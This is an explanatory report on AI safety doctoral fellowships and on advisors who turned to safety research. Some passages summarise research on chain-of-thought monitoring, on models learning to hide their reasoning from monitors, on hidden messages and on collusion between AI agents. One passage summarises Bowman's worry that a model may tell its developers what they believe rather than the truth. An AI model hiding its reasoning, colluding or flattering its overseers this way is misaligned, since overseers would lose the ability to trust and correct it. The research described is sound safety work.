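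Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team in February 2025, about two and a half years after starting at Berkeley. MATS's *Erik Jenner* describes him as a former PhD student and doesn't mention a doctorate. At DeepMind he has worked on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. This work includes a paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He has also mentored more than a dozen people through MATS, CHAI internships and other programs. Gleave argues that the point of a PhD is to become a research lead, and Jenner had done much of a research lead's work within a few years of enrolling.

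### Usman Anwar

Before the fellowship, Anwar had published a 2021 paper at ICML that proposed a way for an AI agent to infer from demonstrations which constraints the demonstrator was respecting. A person driving to work, for instance, wants to arrive quickly but also avoids the sidewalk, and a system that copies only the goal could miss this. A second paper, in 2022, used Bayesian methods to represent the agent's uncertainty about the constraints, so that the agent could request the most informative examples.

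His PhD plan continued this work. The Future of Life Institute's page *Usman Anwar* lists his subjects as constraint learning, impact regularizers (penalties that discourage an agent from causing side effects) and generalization to new conditions. His stated aim was to build useful, "human-aligned" systems that could learn from people and each other.

Judging by the selected papers on his website, Anwar seems to have moved away from constraint learning soon afterwards. One paper from 2024 found that combining several reward models helps with overoptimization, in which a system's measured reward rises while its real performance gets worse. The same year he published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* with 41 co-authors. It is more than 150 pages long, identifies 18 challenges and poses over 200 research questions. In 2025 he and his colleagues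 showed that a game-playing agent had learned to plan internally without a built-in planning method.

His latest work, from 2026, is about whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought to catch bad behavior. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning, and Anwar and his co-authors propose a training objective to prevent this. Another paper describes a way to detect steganography, or hidden messages, by testing whether a text helps its intended recipient more than it helps an outside monitor.

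Jenner and Anwar began with reward functions and constraints, and each then looked for evidence of planning inside a game-playing network. Both are now interested in monitoring chains of thought, one at a company and the other at a university, though neither had mentioned it in their 2022 plans. So the fellowship's definition did not require students to keep to the topics they had proposed, and an applicant's research statement is a poor guide to the research the fellowship will eventually fund.

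Anwar is in the final year of his PhD and seems undecided about what to do next. On his website, he invites readers to "pitch me on what I should do post-PhD".

### Whether the award changed anyone's subject

The fellowship funded Jenner's AI safety research, but it was almost certainly not the reason he chose the field. He had worked on alignment with CHAI and was writing about it publicly before he enrolled.

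There is less evidence about why Anwar chose safety research. Learning constraints from demonstrations is useful for safety, but a student could publish on it in 2021 without any concern about existential risk, and his website doesn't explain how he came to the subject. Open Philanthropy also gave him £5,000 for machine-learning research with Krueger, in an undated grant from its program on risks from advanced AI. He won Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship as well, so he would probably have worked on safety under Krueger without Buterin's money.

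The same reasoning applies to others in the class of 2022. Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein all held both fellowships, and the two funders split the cost equally. If the Future of Life Institute had offered nothing, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid the full cost, and its money had fewer restrictions on topic. Chen had interned at CHAI before her PhD, and Treutlein was already studying learned optimization, the possibility that a trained model runs its own internal search for solutions.

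Bailey's case is similar, though he applied after ChatGPT came out. He had done research at CHAI as an undergraduate. His website credits both a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and the Buterin award, and Stanford might have given him comparable freedom without the Buterin award.

The most likely exception is Jin, who was already a doctoral student in language processing and gave her subjects in 2022 as social good and causality. Open Philanthropy places her work under "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", safety researchers' terms for, respectively, getting a model to pursue a goal reliably and choosing the right goal. She may have thought of her work in those terms for years, or she may have adopted them when safety funders became interested. A research plan published before her application would help settle this.

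The institute did want to reach people who would change direction. In the call for the class of 2024, it asked current students to explain how the fellowship would let them continue safety research that had no other funding, or switch into the area. It hasn't said how many winners planned to switch. The best test of whether the fellowship changed what people researched would be to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out. If most of them wrote safety dissertations anyway, the fellowship mainly changed who funded them. The first round alone had around 90 unsuccessful applicants, including those for the postdoctoral award, but nobody seems to have followed them up.

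Even when a student has already chosen a subject, an award can lead them to take a PhD place over a job, or allow a professor without a suitable grant to accept one more student. Fellows also meet at workshops, and three members of the first class (Casper, Chen and Anwar) helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of training models with human feedback. They might have met anyway, since safety was a small field in 2022.

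### The promise to give away half of a company salary

Before accepting the money, fellows must now agree to donate half of their gross pay, including any bonus or stock options, if they take a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The fellow and the institute have to agree on the charity.

The condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The condition also covers joining their safety teams. Fellows confirm that they know the institute considers such a move "a net negative for humanity", but they don't have to say they agree.

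The promise's cost to a fellow depends on how much of the donation is tax-deductible. On an assumed salary of $300,000 taxed at a flat 30%, a fellow would keep $210,000 without the promise, $105,000 if the donation were fully deductible, and $60,000 if none of it were. Even $60,000 is more than the fellowship's stipend, so a fellow could afford to join a company, but they would have a strong financial reason to wait two years or go somewhere else.

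The institute probably added the condition between late 2023 and late 2025. CHAI's notice in 2021, Jones's newsletter in 2022, Chen and Jin's call for the class of 2023 and the call for the class of 2024 do not mention it, though a short announcement could have left it out. It appears in the terms for the round that closed on 21 November 2025. The same wording appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, whose last round closed in January 2026.

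The wording refers to anyone awarded a fellowship in future, so it should bind the class of 2026. It may also bind the class of 2025, but probably not earlier classes. Jenner won his fellowship in 2022 and went to one of the named companies in 2025, and there is no sign that he had made such a promise.

Some points remain open even for those who did agree to it. The text has no end date for the donations. It is also unclear whether a fellow who leaves the PhD early has "completed" the fellowship, whether a summer internship counts as a job, and what would happen if one of the named companies began to campaign for binding rules.

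The institute's stated reason is that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The worry is reasonable, because a student who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described similar pressure on researchers inside the company. Halving the pay weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. The bigger claim, that even safety researchers do net harm by joining these companies, needs a separate argument, which the fellowship's terms don't include.

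Published objections to the condition are hard to find, perhaps because it is recent and covers so few people, but the fellows' work offers grounds for one. Safety researchers inside a company can study its newest models and influence how it uses them, which academics often complain they can't do. Jenner's work on monitoring and control at Google DeepMind fits the institute's definition of existential safety research. On the institute's view, he may still be doing harm, because good safety staff can make a dangerous company look responsible or help it move faster. The disagreement is over whether that harm outweighs the value of the research, and the fellows' records aren't enough to resolve it.

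The condition could also change who applies. Most US computing PhDs whose jobs are known go into industry, and strong applicants often have other funding offers. Someone who wants to keep the option of joining a frontier lab might prefer an award like Bailey's Stanford fellowship. The institute may accept that, since the remaining applicants would be more likely to share its view of the companies. But it would then be selecting people partly by their opinion of AI companies, which is a poor predictor of how good their research will be.

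### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction", and gives no date for a decision. According to the institute's *Fellowships*, the pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and a fellowship for PhD students working on US-China AI governance.

It has not said what prompted the review. The review may concern the small classes, the new employment condition or doubts about whether a five-year degree is the right thing to fund, but that is a guess.

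Few people will lose money directly, because the institute had been appointing only two or three doctoral fellows a year. The loss is greater for people applying this December to start a PhD in autumn 2027, who have one fewer way to fund a safety dissertation without relying on an advisor's grant. The notice is about new applications and includes no change for existing fellows, so the institute could be paying the class of 2026 until 2031.

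## OpenAI's graduate fellowship and the Cooperative AI fellowship

The Buterin Fellowship, now paused, pays for an entire doctorate. OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship, introduced in December 2023, lasted only one year. It gave graduate students $150,000 and did not require previous work on alignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact with one another, chose its first doctoral fellows in January 2025 and has since stopped offering fellows living stipends.

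### OpenAI's offer in 2023

OpenAI's graduate fellowship was part of a $10 million grant program run by its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he had made the program happen and that applications were due by 18 February 2024.

OpenAI offered each fellow $150,000, half as a living stipend and half for computing and other research costs, according to its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic labs, non-profits and independent researchers could apply for larger grants, up to $2 million. The company said it was "actively looking" for people who wanted to work on alignment for the first time.

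The $75,000 stipend is about twice what the median research assistant in an American computing department earns in twelve months. The additional $75,000 in research money was more unusual. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, it would rent eight powerful chips around the clock for about five months. A University of Virginia professor received $200,000 from the same program, according to the university, and a student fellow's combined $150,000 was three-quarters of that amount.

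OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students. It told applicants that it wanted students to decide how to use the money, rather than their universities or "other intermediaries". A student who needs an advisor's computing budget has to persuade the advisor that an experiment is worth running, and an advisor with no background in alignment may not agree. OpenAI asked fellows for a short progress email every quarter and expected them to make their results public.

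Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, paid for part of the program, but his share is uncertain. OpenAI said only that it was launching the grants "in partnership with" him. One commenter claimed at the time that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, but cited no source.

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 applicants, according to a *Research Highlight* from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago where one of the winning professors works. That rate, less than 2%, is much lower than in the Buterin Fellowship's first round. It covers every kind of grant, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how many of the 50 were students.

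### The research OpenAI wanted

Companies commonly align current models by having people compare a model's answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI worried that this would stop working once people couldn't judge the answers. It gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for danger before running it.

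The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalization, which studies the problem using existing models. A small model labels training examples and gets some wrong. Researchers train a larger model on those labels and test it against the correct answers. If the larger model beats the small one, it has done more than copy its supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI had done this with GPT-4 and a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 typically did better than its supervisor. But according to TTIC, training on the weak labels alone was not enough.

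This was a good topic for newcomers because students could run versions of the experiment on small open models, and reviewers with no interest in superintelligence could still judge the results. The findings may not carry over to people supervising a superhuman system, since a small model's mistakes may be quite different from a person's.

OpenAI also asked for work on interpretability (it suggested building a lie detector for AI) and on using AI systems to help with scalable oversight. It listed honesty, adversarial robustness and tests for models too. Many students of language models could have found a topic close to their existing work, which made applying easier but made it harder for OpenAI to tell who was changing research direction.

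### Two fellows and an Oxford student

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of its student fellows. Two of them mention the award on their CVs or websites, but neither is an example of a student who moved into safety research because of the money and stayed.

Kenneth Li held the award at Harvard, where he also had a university fellowship. He had already done the sort of research OpenAI wanted. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which they could read and alter. In another paper that year, Li and his colleagues showed that changing a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could make it answer more truthfully.

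Li published two papers at ICML in 2025, late enough for the award to have supported them. One found that a little toxic text in a model's early training data can make the model easier to align later. In the other, language models communicated by exchanging activations, which Li describes as less compute-intensive, faster and better than using words. A human overseer would have no conversation to read, so the method's value for safety is doubtful. Li finished his PhD in May 2025, and his website, last updated that month, doesn't mention a next job.

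Alisa Liu began her PhD at the University of Washington in 2020 and won a National Science Foundation fellowship in 2022. Before the OpenAI award, she worked mainly on controlling what language models write and creating data to train them. She had also won $5,000 in a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

Since 2024, most of Liu's papers have been about tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a language model processes. One shows how to infer a developer's data mix from the way its tokenizer splits text, which could help outsiders check what companies say about their training data. Most of the others are about making models handle text better. She has also contributed to several open models and has collaborated with NVIDIA since December 2024. Stanford Data Science's *Alisa Liu* lists the OpenAI fellowship among her sources of support but does not mention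 safety when describing her research.

Liu did co-write a NeurIPS 2024 paper on aligning a model with several objectives at once. Submissions were due in May, about a month after OpenAI named its winners, so the award probably had little to do with the paper. She may have used the money for alignment experiments that never became a paper. Still, her record suggests that a generous year of funding doesn't keep a student working on a subject after the year ends.

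OpenAI also funded doctoral research through its ordinary grants. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes a grant based on the ideas of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student who planned to study the internal reasoning of language models. The principal investigator was Philip Torr, a professor known for computer vision, so Venhoff didn't have the independent budget that OpenAI wanted its fellows to have. But the grant's stated goals were his own, which is true for few research assistants, and two supervisors had backed the proposal. For a student starting a doctorate, that may matter more than a year of independence.

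### After the Superalignment team

The fellows had hardly started when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) recounts.

OpenAI seems to have kept funding the existing awards. Oxford announced Venhoff's grant that November, six months after the team had gone, and there is no public sign that OpenAI withdrew money from anyone. The fellows probably lost contact with the team, though. OpenAI had promised them a Slack group with its researchers and planned to hold office hours, but it's unclear how much of this happened.

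The fellowship seems to have ended after one round. OpenAI had said it would last one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it if it went well. OpenAI hasn't explained why no second round followed. The loss of the team is the obvious explanation, though the original $10 million may have run out.

Schmidt still funds universities another way, through Schmidt Sciences, which he founded with his wife Wendy. It has a program for academic research on AI safety, and OpenAI gives researchers in the program access to models. This could help a student whose professor wins a grant, but the professor would again control the budget.

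### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a new research program for people outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and applicants don't have to be students. OpenAI (2026) prioritizes research ability, technical judgment and execution over credentials. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that applicants need no particular academic qualification.

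Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Over 21 weeks, the pay comes to about $81,000, and the computing could add about $70,000. The total is close to the $150,000 that the Superalignment Fellowship provided for a whole year.

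The fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at Constellation, a non-profit research center in Berkeley. They have to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a benchmark. They get credits for OpenAI's public models but no access to its internal systems, which removes one of the usual reasons for doing safety research at a company.

Doctoral students can apply, and Exame lists student visas among those OpenAI accepts. But Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* reports that fellows must work full-time. The fellowship also runs through an autumn semester and into the start of the next. An enrolled student would need a leave of absence or an advisor willing to count the project toward the dissertation. The 2023 award let students change their research topic without leaving their programs, while the 2026 fellowship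 better suits people who are between degrees or don't want one.

OpenAI's research priorities have also changed. In 2023 every suggested topic was meant to help control superhuman AI. The 2026 list includes safety evaluation, ethics, privacy, serious misuse and oversight of AI agents, and OpenAI wants work relevant to existing systems as well as future ones. A student could work on most of these topics without having any view about superintelligence.

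OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation reporting that the company had dissolved its safety teams. The Next Web was skeptical that outside fellows could make up for the loss. The timing is weak evidence about the program, since OpenAI must have arranged the mentors and office space earlier. But the company knew that journalists were asking about its safety research, so it may have chosen the day with the investigation in mind. The Next Web's doubt is harder to answer, because fellows without internal access can't do everything an internal team could.

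OpenAI doesn't seem to have named the first fellows. The program may also help it recruit. Anthropic runs a similar program and has hired over 35% of its past fellows.

### Research on cooperation among AI systems

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on a narrower subject. Its fellows study problems that arise when several parties interact, at least some of them AI systems, such as whether agents working for different owners will bargain honestly or collude. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, so most of the work by the Buterin fellows Jenner and Anwar would be out of scope. It's also less interested in agents that share a goal, because it thinks the most important failures happen when goals differ.

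The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces sixteen fellows, chosen from 177 applications in the first round. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for fourteen places in the next round, so the success rate fell from about 9% to 6%.

Aashiq Muhamed, one of the 2026 fellows, is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who spent four years building AI systems at Amazon. His project is about collusion between AI agents. Two agents selling the same product might both keep their prices high because they secretly agreed to, or because each worked out separately that high prices are profitable, and their behavior could look the same either way. Muhamed is building tests that examine what happens inside the models as well as what they do. Another fellow is studying collusion through agents' behavior in a simulated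 research lab, where some of the agents are decoys that tempt the others to conspire.

Tianyi Qiu works on disagreements about values. He starts from reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for the state someone reaches by adjusting their general principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. Qiu wants to make this idea practical for researchers studying situations where people and AI systems influence each other, so that it could help settle differences between people, or between a person's past and present views. One difficulty is that an AI system may change the values it is supposed to follow. The project is more philosophical than Muhamed's and probably harder to test.

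Both projects could be relevant to serious harm from AI, but the fellowship also includes people who would probably not be counted as safety researchers. The 2026 group includes students of statistics, cognitive science and information, and several fellows work on how AI could help groups of people deliberate. One fellow, Alistair Letcher of Oxford, writes that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else.

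The foundation probably reinforces people's choice of research field more often than it causes it. Nine of the fourteen fellows in 2026 were already doctoral students when it announced them. In the first group, two were studying at Carnegie Mellon under Vincent Conitzer, in a lab devoted to cooperative AI, and one was a research engineer at the foundation itself. When the foundation assesses applications, it considers whether similar research would soon happen anyway, but its criteria don't include whether the applicant would do the research without the fellowship.

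### The cut for 2027

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and travel to the foundation's events. The fellowship won't pay tuition or a living stipend for 2027. Fellows can apply to renew each year if they stay on the subject and the foundation has the money.

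The foundation gives no reason for the change, which had partly begun a year earlier. In 2026 it announced living stipends only for "CAIF Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants. They could receive up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, but 1% of 240 applicants is two or three people. One such stipend would cover the new budgets of five fellows, so the foundation may want to fund more people. But it hasn't said how many fellows it will appoint, and it could equally be trying to save money.

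| Award | Length | Money to live on | Money for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fellowship, 2024 | One year | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Under five months | About $81,000 | Up to about $70,000, plus model credits |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | Yearly budgets; top-ups for up to three years | Up to $40,000 a year, for the top-ranked few | Conference and computing budgets |
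| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2027 | One year, renewable | None | $7,000 a year |

### What a short or partial award can change

The effect of a one-year award depends heavily on when it comes, since one year is less than a fifth of the median American doctorate in computer science. Liu was near the end of her fourth year when OpenAI chose her, and Li finished about a year after the winners were named. A student at that stage already has most of a dissertation. The money can pay for larger experiments or a last paper, but few would start again on a new subject.

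A second-year student has more room to change. Suppose one is working on a medical imaging grant and wins an award like OpenAI's. For a year, the student can run weak-to-strong experiments without fitting them to the grant. When the award ends, about three and a half years of the degree remain at the median pace. The student may have to return to medical imaging unless a good paper from the funded year has attracted other support. Six months on an idea that fails would use up half the funded year.

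Open Philanthropy granted Princeton $500,000 over four years so that Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, two students who worked on optimization algorithms under Elad Hazan, could explore moving to alignment. The grant also paid for teaching and developing a course. Four years is long enough to learn a new field, have a project fail and still write a dissertation, and the students didn't have to find a new advisor first.

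The Cooperative AI Foundation's budget for 2027 replaces none of a student's stipend, so it can't free the student from an advisor's grant. It's most useful to someone whose living costs are already covered, such as Annie Ulichney, a 2026 fellow at Berkeley with a National Science Foundation fellowship. Such a student may still need a few thousand dollars of computing and an introduction to other researchers. At the same assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, half of the $7,000 would run eight chips for about a week, which is enough for small experiments on open models. A fellow who lost the award by changing topic would lose $7,600 a year, so the award puts only light pressure on fellows to keep their topic.

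Applications for 2027 close on 20 December 2026, and the foundation aims to decide by the end of January. American departments are still choosing students then, so an applicant could tell them about the award in time, which is rarely possible with a National Science Foundation fellowship. But the department would still have to fund the student's tuition and stipend, and the award would probably help the application mainly by showing that outside experts liked the proposal.

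## Professors who turned to safety, and the students they supervised

Even a student with a fellowship has to find a professor to supervise them, and in 2021 few professors worked on safety. On 7 November that year, AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, held a panel where four PhD students answered questions about graduate school. One of the main topics was how to choose a supervisor at a university where nobody works on safety.

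Pablo Moreno was at such a university himself. He told applicants to look for a good, open-minded supervisor who would let them go to AI safety camps and conferences, and to ask the supervisor's current students how happy and free they were. If the degree offered little chance to work on safety, he suggested a supervisor who could teach skills they could use later, such as reinforcement learning.

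Stephen Casper thought applicants worried too much about finding a professor who used the word "safety". He argued that many professors already try to make deep networks or automated decisions work better for people, and that a safety paper often differs from theirs mainly in its framing. He advised students to be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about AGI. Rachel Freedman recommended reading a professor's recent papers and pitching one's interests as an extension of that work.

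Reframing works best for topics like robustness, where the same experiment can serve the student's purpose and the advisor's. It helps less when a student worries that a future model will deceive its overseers, because the advisor may not be able to tell whether an experiment is relevant to that risk. A student who wins over an advisor this way has to judge the experiment's relevance alone.

Lewis Hammond said he knew several people with a strong interest in safety who were doing ordinary AI research for their PhDs and planned to switch to safety afterwards. That delay is a serious drawback if time is short.

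Students could also find colleagues elsewhere, as Casper had by writing two papers with someone he had never met. He recommended choosing a subfield, reading 40 or 50 papers on it and then writing something, such as a survey. He said he would trade any class he had taken for one of these exercises. Hammond added that in a busy professor's lab, postdocs and senior students may do most of the supervising, so applicants should find out who they are.

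Two of the panelists needed this advice less than their audience did. Freedman was at CHAI, the Berkeley safety center, and had applied to top American programs because she knew people there did this research. By 2025, Casper, a Buterin fellow, was in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). But Freedman thought that safety had become much more acceptable in ordinary labs since she applied, and that a top program might no longer be worth the effort for its own sake.

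### Why Sam Bowman changed subject

Sam Bowman joined New York University (NYU) in 2016, straight from a Stanford PhD on neural networks for language. He was known for building tests of language understanding. For one, crowdworkers wrote about 500,000 pairs of sentences, and a model had to label the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

By 2022 he was leading NYU's Alignment Research Group. In the post introducing the group, he wrote that models had matched people on most of the language benchmarks that researchers considered credible in 2018 or 2019. Models were also gaining abilities that nobody had designed, such as GPT-3's picking up a task from a few examples. He thought it plausible that another decade or so of such progress would produce human-like behavior in most language use, reasoning and planning.

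Bowman then made the familiar argument from instrumental convergence, and worried that people who can't follow a capable system's reasoning may not notice in time that it is seeking power. He added that experimenters could face a problem when they train a model to be truthful and appear to succeed. A model that knows little about its situation has probably learned to try to tell the truth, but one that understands who is training it may have learned to tell its developers what they believe. The difference won't show until the developers are wrong. Bowman accepted that models of the time lacked this awareness, which he found partly reassuring, but it also left researchers without a good example to study.

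Bowman chose alignment over policy because his training was in language processing and many open alignment problems looked like language-processing research. He made the same case to his former advisor Chris Potts in an interview (Potts, *Podcast episode*, 2023). He said that developers first teach a model about language and the world, then communicate what they want it to do, and that alignment is about the second stage. Potts objected that this described the everyday practice of the whole field. That seems a fair criticism of the word "alignment", but it also means that Bowman's students could move into alignment without learning new skills.

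Bowman turned to safety before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have prompted the change. He went on leave to work at Anthropic in the summer of 2022, and before that he had circulated a position paper to introduce language researchers to AI risk. When he shared the paper, he wrote that most of the people he met at conferences seemed never to have heard the arguments. He built it around a dispute language researchers already cared about, whether researchers were understating what language models could do. This reframing is close to what Casper advises students to do, though Bowman was a professor.

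Bowman says that some of these ideas reached him through people in effective altruism, whom he met after he started giving to charity. He doesn't credit a student, though Ethan Perez, a PhD student at NYU, took up the subject before he did. In the final year of his PhD, Perez was already working on aligning language models with human preferences and hiring interns to start in early 2022. He wrote papers with Bowman, led a contest they ran together to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and had moved to Anthropic by the time Bowman spoke to Potts. Perez probably influenced Bowman, but this is an inference from dates and shared papers.

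### What the students worked on

Before the change, Bowman's students mostly studied language. Wang, whom Bowman supervised jointly with Kyunghyun Cho, worked on GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. Warstadt wrote his dissertation, *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition* (2022), on what neural networks can reveal about how people learn grammar. He submitted it to the linguistics department in September 2022, around the time the alignment group began.

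Other students contributed to alignment papers without giving up their own topics. In 2022 Bowman and a large team released QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages several thousand words long. Four of his co-authors on it, including the doctoral students Angelica Chen and Jason Phang, then worked with him and Perez on a test of debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight. In a debate, two debaters argue for different answers, and a person who can't check everything decides between them. The students' experience with reading tests suited these experiments, in which people answered hard reading questions after seeing an argument for each side. The team found that the arguments did not help. A second paper that year allowed each side a reply and found the same result.

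About a dozen researchers joined the alignment group when it started. Bowman warned that not all of them would endorse everything he had written, so membership alone is poor evidence that a student shared his worries.

Jacob Pfau probably did share them, and had them before he arrived. His CV lists a philosophy master's, finished just before he started at NYU in autumn 2022, with a dissertation on decision theories and AI. He had also worked on how reinforcement-learning systems generalize wrongly. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* describes his first project there as demonstrating that language models can fail to generalize honestly, one of the topics on Bowman's list for the group.

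Chen is a more mixed case. Her NYU Center for Data Science biography, *Angelica Chen*, lists her interests as language understanding, robustness and generalization. In 2023 she worked with Bowman, Perez and others on training models with human preferences and written feedback, which is close to alignment. Her own website still lists learning from feedback as an interest, but she has also taken up biological applications of language models. Phang co-wrote both the reading and debate papers, but in his fifth year he described his interests as transfer learning and efficient ways to tune models, according to Underline's *Jason Phang*.

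None of these students clearly changed dissertation topics because Bowman turned to safety. Pfau came to work on safety, Perez was working on it before Bowman, and Chen and Phang took part while keeping other interests. But a student who did switch because of him might look much the same, since students' websites seldom explain why one project followed another.

### How an advisor's new subject reaches a student

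Admissions are probably the quickest way for a professor to change what a lab studies. When Bowman announced his group, he expected to hire a couple more PhD students in the next round. A professor who is hiring can choose students who, like Pfau, already want to work on alignment, which shifts the lab's research even if no current member changes their mind.

A professor who changes subject still has to deliver what older grants promised, so two students of the same professor can face quite different pressures, depending on which grant pays them. Open Philanthropy paid for the initial work on debate in Bowman's group, so someone employed on that money had good reason to work on debate. But Bowman also had funding from the National Science Foundation and Google.

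A second- or third-year student can try out alignment research before committing to it by joining one paper and then returning to the dissertation. Bowman's list of project ideas included one small enough for this, "sandwiching", in which people try to solve a task with help from an unreliable model that knows something they don't. The researchers pick a task that experts can solve, so they can check the answers.

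The advisor's letter of recommendation matters at the end of the degree. An advisor who knows alignment can explain to an outside committee why an unfamiliar problem was difficult. When Freedman applied for her PhD, she had similarly asked technical researchers to vouch for knowledge that her transcript didn't show. An advisor's change of field could also hurt a student who stays in the old one. A linguistics department will want a letter from a linguist, and may give less weight to one from an advisor who now works on something else.

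### When the advisor goes to a company

Bowman's leave was supposed to be short. In February 2023 he told Potts he was glad to be on sabbatical that year and talked about his plans for when it ended. The NYU Alignment Research Group advertised a *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* for that spring. The job paid at least $90,000 a year and called for four years of research experience and some experience mentoring. The person hired would lead projects with help from students and junior staff. Bowman was hiring a postdoc to supervise, an arrangement Hammond had warned applicants about.

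Bowman later extended his sabbatical, describing it on his NYU page as lasting "through at least 2025". During the leave he would continue advising research but take no new students. He now writes on his personal site that he led the group from 2022 to 2024, and a copy of his biography from September 2026, Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, refers in the past tense to when he was active at NYU. He was on leave for practically the whole life of the group, and Pfau enrolled a few months after the leave began.

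When an advisor leaves for a company, a student can lose regular meetings, a salary from the advisor's grants, someone with authority to approve the dissertation, and a well-informed recommendation letter. Existing students are better off if the professor takes leave rather than resigning, because a professor on leave can still provide some of these. But the professor's name stays on the department's website, so applicants may write to someone who isn't admitting students.

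NYU's students had some protection because its language group often shared them. Phang had three advisors, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Jason Phang*. Pfau's biography names both Bowman and He He as supervisors, but the department lists only He He as his faculty advisor. Chen's biography names Cho and Bowman, but the department and her own site mention only Cho as her advisor. The remaining professors already knew the students they shared with Bowman. It is less clear that they could replace his knowledge of alignment. Of He He and Cho, only He He is on 80,000 Hours' list of possible safety supervisors.

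Those who can be traced seem to have done well. In December 2025, Pfau was still an NYU student but was also a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, according to MATS's *Jacob Pfau*. Asa Cooper Stickland, a former postdoc of Bowman's, works there too (MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*). Shi Feng, a postdoc Bowman and He supervised together, has become an assistant professor at George Washington University. Phang is at OpenAI, according to the unofficial directory LLMpeople (*Jason Phang*). A student who had lost heart and quit would be much harder to find, so these cases don't prove that the leave was harmless.

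Bowman still trains people, as a MATS mentor while working at Anthropic (MATS, *Sam Bowman*). His trainees get close contact with a company's research, but for months rather than years, and the mentorship doesn't lead to a doctorate.

### David Krueger's move to Montreal

David Krueger kept working on AI safety when he changed universities. He had already worked on it as an intern at Google DeepMind in 2018 when he became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021, so his students knew they were applying to a safety researcher. His work at Cambridge included goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *What is David Krueger working on?* gives the example of an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to that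 corner.

Usman Anwar, the Buterin fellow, arrived with funding from two foundations that wanted safety research. Krueger may well have influenced Anwar's later shift toward large language models, but didn't have to persuade him to take safety seriously.

Krueger left for the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in the same city, in 2024, but Anwar stayed enrolled at Cambridge. Anwar's fellowships didn't depend on Krueger's Cambridge grants, so he had less reason than most to worry about the move. Following an advisor abroad can mean a new application, a new visa and new degree requirements. Someone two years into a British doctorate would usually do better to finish there and meet their advisor by video, while a first-year student in a longer program might gain from transferring.

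An advisor who moves to another university, as Krueger did from Cambridge to Montreal, can keep publishing with old students and admit new ones. Government and non-profit work can also take up an advisor's time, as company work does. Krueger helped set up the UK AI Security Institute as a research director in 2023, and in 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that organizes the public against AI risks.

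### Yoshua Bengio, Mila and LawZero

Krueger had done his graduate work in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his advisors. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. Krueger had been working on the subject for at least five years by then.

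The biography attributes Bengio's decision to the rapid progress of private companies toward AGI. Krueger's arguments may have prepared Bengio for it, and this is the case that most suggests a student pushed an advisor. But those arguments evidently weren't enough to make Bengio change direction while Krueger was still a student.

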